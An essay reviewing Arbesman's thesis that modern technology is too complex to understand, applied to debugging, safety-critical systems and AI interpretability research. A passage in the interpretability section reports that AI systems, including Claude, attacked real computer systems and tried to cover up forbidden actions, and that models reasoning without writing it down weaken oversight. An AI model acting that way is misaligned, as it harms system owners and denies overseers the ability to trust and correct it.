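She can use a simulation to find out how much delay is too much. Arbesman recommends simulation because it shows people the bounds of a system's behaviour even if they don't understand all its details. Her simulation generates requests for a popular slot at random, one every five minutes on average. If the copy is *d* seconds behind, the chance that a second patient asks for the slot before the copy shows it as taken is 1 − e^(−d/300). That is about 0.3% for a one-second delay and about 18% for a one-minute delay.

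She still doesn't know what slows the copy at eight o'clock. The database team knows that the copy sometimes falls behind. The finance department runs a large report at eight every morning but has never heard of the copy. Connecting these two facts takes a generalist. When Arbesman discussed the book on the podcast Five Good Questions, he was asked about "T-shaped" people. *Expert Generalists*, an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, defines them as people with deep knowledge of one topic and shallow knowledge of many others. Such a person might have asked finance about its reports in the first week.

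The hospital could move the report to midnight. A better fix is to have the main database reject a second booking for any slot, whatever the copy shows, because this will still work when another job slows the copy next year.

The method works well here partly because the bug happened 40 times. A fault that happens only once and destroys the evidence leaves very little to catalogue.

### Three reviewers

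An experienced engineer would call all this debugging and might wonder what biology has added. Robert Lucky reacted similarly in IEEE Spectrum, where he summarized Arbesman's advice as "just get over it". In the longer text that BINUS University reposted, he calls the book's account of complexity "familiar territory to us engineers". His summary is unfair because Arbesman does propose things to do, but Lucky is right that they are familiar. Netflix had its monkey programs by 2011, five years before the book came out. The advice is probably more useful to managers and officials, who may be tempted to see bugs as embarrassing instead of learning from them.

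Dave Bacon, a software developer, agrees with the diagnosis but wishes the book covered the techniques that people in his job use every day. He writes that he has to go to work tomorrow and build something that works. He thinks distributed computing, in which many machines share a task, has good ideas for this. The hospital's repair is one example. Another is that Netflix shows customers a general list of popular titles when the service that makes personal recommendations fails. Neither requires anyone to know why the failure happened. Arbesman does value such tools, especially abstraction, but an engineer with a system to run might well prefer a chapter on them to another comparison with whales.

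Alexander doubts the contrast between physics and biology more broadly. Physicists gave up on total knowledge long ago, as he argued with Newton, and biologists have built grand systems too, such as Linnaeus's classification of all living things. Arbesman concedes most of this. He calls the two ways of thinking "often complementary" and counts Darwin as a unifier. He could add that Newton at least had a law that predicted gravity's effects, while nobody has a comparable law for the tax agency's software.

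Even so, Arbesman's own evidence supports Alexander. Highly optimized tolerance is an example of physics thinking. Its inventors apply one small model, with nearly all the detail removed, to forests, cells and computer networks. Carlson and Doyle even suggest that a coarse model with a good account of outside disturbances may be more accurate than a detailed model of a system's internal interactions. The hospital needed theory too. Its staff recorded the time of each double booking because someone expected faults to depend on how busy the computers were.

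### Who is responsible?

When nobody can fully understand a system, its makers are less to blame for some of the faults that hurt people. Perhaps no one at the hospital could have foreseen that a finance report would cause double bookings. But anyone who accepts Arbesman's thesis has to expect faults of some kind, so she can't claim to be surprised that there was one. Because she only partly understands the system, she has extra duties, such as limiting the damage from a fault she hasn't thought of and keeping records that would explain it.

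Whether companies will do this depends partly on who suffers when they don't. At Netflix, the engineers who write a service also operate it, so they have to get up and fix it when it breaks at night. Naked Capitalism's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2015) doubts that incentives are so good elsewhere, because business has come to prize efficiency, and highly efficient systems are fragile, like a Formula One car that is built for speed and lasts only one race. In the forest model, a safety margin reduces yield. Humility alone is unlikely to persuade a company to accept such a loss when most of the benefit may go to strangers.

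An engineer who discussed the book in EE World thought poking and prodding might be adequate for systems on which no lives depend, like a friend's broken printer. He was more hesitant about driverless vehicles, because even their designers could not explain some of the software in detail. He is right to want a stricter standard there. When Netflix shuts down a server as an experiment, the worst likely result is an interrupted film, but the same experiment on an aircraft in flight would endanger people who never agreed to take part.

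Makers of safety-critical systems should therefore disturb them on test rigs and in simulations. They should also keep the part that prevents a catastrophe small enough to understand thoroughly. A device that cuts engine power whenever the driver brakes hard can be simple even if the rest of the car's software is not, but it needs its own hardware. Otherwise, the fault it guards against may disable it too. Requiring full understanding of the whole car would go too far because, according to Arbesman, the extra rules that make a self-driving car safer also make it harder to understand. A regulator could reasonably approve such a car on strong evidence that it rarely fails and that a simpler system will stop the car when it does.

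## Does the argument hold for AI?

Arbesman counted AI among the technologies that nobody understands, even when they are new. When a Reddit user asked him in July 2016 for an example of something too complex to understand, he named machine learning first, ahead of cars. In machine learning, a computer uses data to adjust a system's numbers until its output is good enough. He said the resulting systems have too many interacting variables and parameters for anyone to hold in mind. People know the algorithm and can see the output, but may never learn in detail how the system got from one to the other.

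He added that such systems have "little reason at all to accord with how we can think", but he did not see this as a reason to avoid them. Neural networks, which underlie most current AI, can find solutions that would never occur to a person, although he granted that a solution people understand is easier to debug.

Hillis went further the same year, in the essay that the Long Now Foundation republished. He discusses programs that a computer evolves by mutating, breeding and selecting candidates over many generations. He says the idea that one line of such a program has a specific purpose "is probably ill-formed". Simulated evolution keeps whatever works, instead of adding each part to do a job as an engineer would. His example is a set of simulated walking machines that evolved on the Connection Machine, an early parallel computer. They exploited a rounding error in the arithmetic hardware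 that the programmers did not know about, so nobody could have explained the walk by studying the program alone.

Hillis also expected control to be a problem. People had already let companies and governments act on their behalf, and he thought they would reach the same uneasy balance of power with machines that learn. People would try to build checks and balances into these machines "to keep their goals aligned with ours". Hillis identified early the problem that researchers now call alignment, but he offered no method for solving it.

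### Two kinds of opacity

The tax agency's software became opaque because many people added to it over decades and then left, but a trained model is opaque because nobody wrote its rules. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, begins as a huge set of random numbers. A training program adjusts them repeatedly to make the model better at predicting the next word of a text. Engineers wrote the training program and can explain it, but they did not choose the resulting numbers.

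A model is in one respect more open than old software, because anyone who has the file can read every number in it and repeat a run with the same input and settings. Unlike the investigators of the Toyota crashes, who lacked evidence, people investigating a model can have all the evidence they want and still not know why it gave an answer. Reading a billion numbers at one per second would take about 32 years and probably wouldn't explain the answer.

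Arbesman's premise about the limits of human minds still applies to AI, but his account of how systems get complicated needs replacing. A training run changes numbers throughout the model rather than adding a new layer of code to an old one. Edge cases still matter, since the training data includes many rare situations, but the model learns to handle them without anyone writing a special rule that an engineer could later look up.

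Interconnection is worse inside a model than in most programs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a single neuron, one of the model's small computing units, typically does several seemingly unrelated jobs. One suspected reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. An engineer would call this a complete failure of abstraction in a program. But it doesn't reflect carelessness, since training rewards good output and usually does not reward an interior that people can follow.

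The claim that nobody fully understands the system is stronger for a trained model than for most of Arbesman's examples. At the hospital with the double bookings, one person understood the database and another understood the finance report, so the problem was to bring them together. The FAA could call two retired programmers about its mainframes, but no engineer at an AI company wrote a particular neuron or remembers what it was for.

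*Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Arbesman's book describes how ordinary such a lack has become. The two disagree less than it seems, because partly understood machines are common, but complicated machines whose inner workings no person designed are much rarer. Amodei still overstates the case a little, since farmers bred wheat and dogs for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

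Most AI products are opaque in both ways. Companies surround a model with ordinary software that stores conversations, searches the web and sends instructions to other programs, and this software can grow into a kluge.

### Biologists of the language model

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a trained model, is a good test of Arbesman's advice. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compare themselves to biologists. They write that simple training algorithms produce intricate mechanisms, just as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms. Their comparison is not with Arbesman's book, but their work is close to what he recommends.

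The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They first trained a second, more readable system to imitate its neurons using 30 million "features", many of which become active for one recognisable concept, such as Texas or a rhyming sound. The imitation was imperfect, so for each prompt they added correction terms for whatever it missed. Nobody can interpret these terms, but their size gives some idea of how incomplete the explanation is. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others, dropped the weak links and grouped related features by hand. This gave them a diagram of the steps the model may have taken. Because the diagram describes the imitation, they tested it on the original model by suppressing some of the features and checking whether the model's behaviour changed as predicted.

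In one case, the researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The diagram showed the two-step route and a shortcut operating alongside it. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland, it answered Sacramento.

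This is a real explanation, because it let the researchers predict what the model would do after a change no ordinary user could make.

A second case supports Arbesman's preference for details over general laws. The researchers had the model finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A language model produces one word at a time, so they expected it to improvise until it had to find a rhyme. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Interfering with these features changed the ending only if the researchers did it at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. It was true that the model produced one word at a time, but this led the researchers to guess the mechanism wrong, and they had to look inside the model to learn how it worked.

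In the case studies, Hillis's remark about purpose seems to hold for individual neurons, but a group of features can have a fairly clear job, such as representing Texas. Training can produce parts with functions that no engineer assigned, but these parts don't match the units that engineers built.

The method has severe limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They chose the published cases because the method had worked on them. Researchers who study models also have a problem that entomologists don't, because companies replace their models every few months. Researchers then have to check whether a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku holds for its successors.

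By late 2026, two leading groups had moved away from the goal of complete explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where the work could directly help make advanced AI safe. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

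One of Lindsey's reasons is that the reasoning many models write out before they answer is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do, so people need to investigate why. The new work is more like investigating accidents than studying anatomy. Lindsey's reasons make understanding AI more urgent but don't show that full understanding is impossible. They do fit Arbesman's view that partial understanding is worth having.

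People who investigate an AI model's behavior may often be unable to find its cause. Lindsey and colleagues could examine the whole model, yet for most of the prompts they tried, they could not satisfactorily explain how it reached its answer. By contrast, the stock exchange could explain its July 2015 outage, one of Arbesman's examples, within about a day. Trained models are therefore better evidence than his own examples for his claim that people sometimes can't explain what a system did, even afterwards.

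### Is prediction enough?

Some people think explanation matters less than both Arbesman's critics and his admirers assume. The writer David Weinberger, for example, has defended relying on predictions that nobody can explain. Weather forecasting is a good example for his case. Arbesman told the podcast host Jim O'Shaughnessy, in *Science, Complexity and Humanistic Computation* (2025), that forecasts have steadily improved as forecasters have added complexity to their models, though no one could keep a whole weather model in their head. Arbesman thinks the right model depends on its purpose. In another 2025 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 304*, he said that a simplified model is more useful when the aim is understanding. The game SimCity is a poor guide to any actual city, but players can learn from it that a complex system may react to their decisions in ways they did not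 intend.

Weather forecasters can do without a complete explanation of the weather partly because they find out every day whether they were right. Predictions about an AI model are less reliable when it is used in situations unlike those in which people tested it. If a company tests a model on customers' questions in English and then offers it in a dozen other languages, the English results give only a rough idea of how well it will do in the others. An explanation of how the model works is most useful for situations that nobody has thought to test.

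A bolder claim would be that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that nobody can explain. If people could write down everything a model does as readable rules, the argument goes, a programmer could turn those rules into a conventional program with the same abilities. But programmers spent decades writing rule-based programs for language, and these were far less capable than today's models. So, by this argument, no such rules exist.

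The last step does not follow. People failed to find good enough rules for the old programs on their own, but such rules might still exist, and people might find them by studying a model that already has the ability. Even if there are too many rules for anyone to read, people could still understand some of them. For example, Lindsey and colleagues explained a good part of how one model uses a valuable ability, inferring a state from a city and then a capital from the state.

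A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Companies train models mainly for tasks that programmers could not do well by writing rules, so the most valuable abilities are likely to be hard to explain in advance. This gives us reason to expect opacity where AI is most useful, but not to value the opacity itself. Arbesman's remark about debugging still applies, because an engineer who can't explain an ability will have trouble fixing it.

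### Code that AI writes and reads

AI also affects the conventional software that Arbesman's book was mostly about, because models now write much of it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term "vibe coding" in February 2025, according to Lux Capital's *The new alchemy of computer coding*. In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, Rachel Thomas (2026) describes it as using AI to create large amounts of very complex code, often without intending for people to read it.

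The programmer Steve Krouse thinks such code is roughly the same as legacy code, since both are "code that nobody understands", as *Interesting links, papers, and tiny thoughts* (2025) reports. The comparison is apt, but the timing differs. The tax agency lost the people who understood its programs over decades, whereas a company can now acquire in an afternoon code that none of its staff has ever understood. This matters a great deal for a payment system, though it need not for a prototype that the company throws away the next day. *Interesting links, papers, and tiny thoughts* points out that vibe coding is a matter of degree and that no professional developer relies on it entirely.

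AI-written code differs from a trained model because its rules are written out in the text. Even when no one has read the code, an engineer usually can, and can then trace a fault and change one line.

The blog post *The AI Tarpit* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up accretion, because models are better at adding code than at removing it. A growing system eventually reaches a "complexity ceiling", where AI can no longer change it reliably without breaking something. The post concedes that human programmers have a ceiling too but argues that skilled people can maintain more complexity. That advantage may not last long, since models are improving quickly. The point about adding and removing code is more durable, because it depends partly on what people ask for, and managers ask for new features but seldom for a smaller program.

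Suppose a company uses AI to double the number of changes its programmers make, and the share it later has to reverse does not rise. That would suggest the changes are no more likely to have obvious faults, but it would be weak evidence about accretion, because companies reverse changes that cause noticeable trouble and leave redundant rules that work. Twice the code can mean about four times as many interactions to check, since the number of pairs grows faster than the number of parts. The doubling would be harmless if the company also removed old code or kept the new parts well separated, but a count of changes can't show whether it did.

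Models can also read code, which may weaken Arbesman's argument. His premise is about what people can keep in mind, and a model can take in far more text at once than a person can. Jim Rutt, the host of The Jim Rutt Show, gave the small example of regular expressions, which are dense strings of symbols for finding patterns in text. Few programmers write them well, but Rutt has found that even early versions of ChatGPT usually got them right within two attempts. Arbesman agreed that the human mind can't hold many things at once and that regular expressions require it to hold a lot.

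An engineer faced with the microcode of the FAA's mainframes today could ask a model to list every place where the code uses a date and explain what each one does. She could then test the answers, for example by setting a test machine's clock to the end of 2006 to see whether a counter runs out then, as the model predicted. Omissions would be harder to detect, so she would still want to search again by another method.

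A model may also be able to connect what different specialists know. Arbesman told O'Shaughnessy that language models help people past "jargon barriers", where one field has solved a problem but people in another don't know what term to search for. As a young researcher, Arbesman and a colleague nearly invented a poor method for grouping data before a statistician down the hall told them the standard one in under a minute. At the hospital, a model with access to both the finance department's schedule and the database records might have connected the eight o'clock report to the double bookings in the first week.

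An AI model can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. If an engineer asks why a tax program treats a certain form differently, the model may produce a plausible story that she has no way to test. But even a partial explanation helps her decide what to check before deleting the rule. Whether AI makes software harder to understand will depend largely on whether companies use it for this sort of maintenance as readily as they use it to write more code.

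### What Arbesman says now

Arbesman's third book, *The Magic of Code* (2025), treats computing as a source of wonder, connected to language, philosophy, biology and art. In *The Magic of Code, History of Computing, and the Future of AI*, the interviewer Eric Jorgenson recalls Arbesman comparing software to sorcery in about 2021, so the book was not simply a response to chatbots.

Arbesman has not revised the 2016 thesis. In the 2025 conversation with O'Shaughnessy, he again cited Hillis and said that people clearly live in the world of the Entanglement. He applied biological thinking to AI, saying that AI systems and other very complex technologies rival living things in complexity and "weirdness". He recommended studying them as the old naturalists did, by collecting glitches and building up a picture piece by piece. He also updated his account of fear and reverence, saying that some people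 now treat AI as beautiful, almost the mind of God, while others think it will kill everyone. He thinks both groups stop asking questions, though he allowed that some concern may be useful.

Arbesman still treats trained models as one more example of overcomplicated technology. He doesn't develop his 2016 remark that there is little reason for the systems machine learning produces to suit human thinking. This is a missed opportunity, because that remark was the best reason he gave for expecting AI to be harder to understand than a tax program.

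Arbesman's tone about what people can do has changed a little. In 2016 he wrote of forces that complicate technology "no matter what we do". When O'Shaughnessy asked him in 2025 whether society should restrict some discoveries, he called it a tough question. He said that people should see progress as the result of many choices, not as forces that push them around, and should therefore start from the sort of world they want and work backwards. The two statements are compatible, because people might choose what to build and still be unable to keep it simple, but the second leaves more room for deliberate policy.

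Arbesman is reluctant to commit himself on most questions about AI's future. He told Rutt that he is bad at prediction and has no firm view on whether language models or some combination of techniques will matter most. He was more enthusiastic about AI as a way for people who can't program to make small pieces of software for themselves and their families. In O'Shaughnessy's *Why the Future Belongs to Curious People* (2026), he said that AI will help open-minded people more than merely clever ones, but he has noticed that some of its keenest users seem frantic and overwhelmed.

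Arbesman says very little about alignment or the danger that AI could escape human control. His main comment, in 2025, was that these are old questions. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, discussed them in *God and Golem, Inc.*, and an episode of the original *Star Trek* covered most of them in the 1960s. This is a useful reminder for anyone who thinks the worry began with chatbots, but the problem is no less serious for being old. It remains unsolved after sixty years of discussion, and Arbesman does not say how he would approach it.

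In 2026 Arbesman recommended, as a general method, the philosopher Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", in which people make small changes, see what goes wrong and adjust. This suits a school system or a booking website, but it assumes that people can survive their errors and notice them in time. The second assumption is already doubtful for an AI system that tries to cover up what it has done. Arbesman came close to raising this difficulty in the same interview. O'Shaughnessy had argued that societies invented fire engines, extinguishers and exits instead of banning fire. Arbesman replied that people had used fire for a very long time before they had any of those things, and that fire departments are only a few hundred years old.
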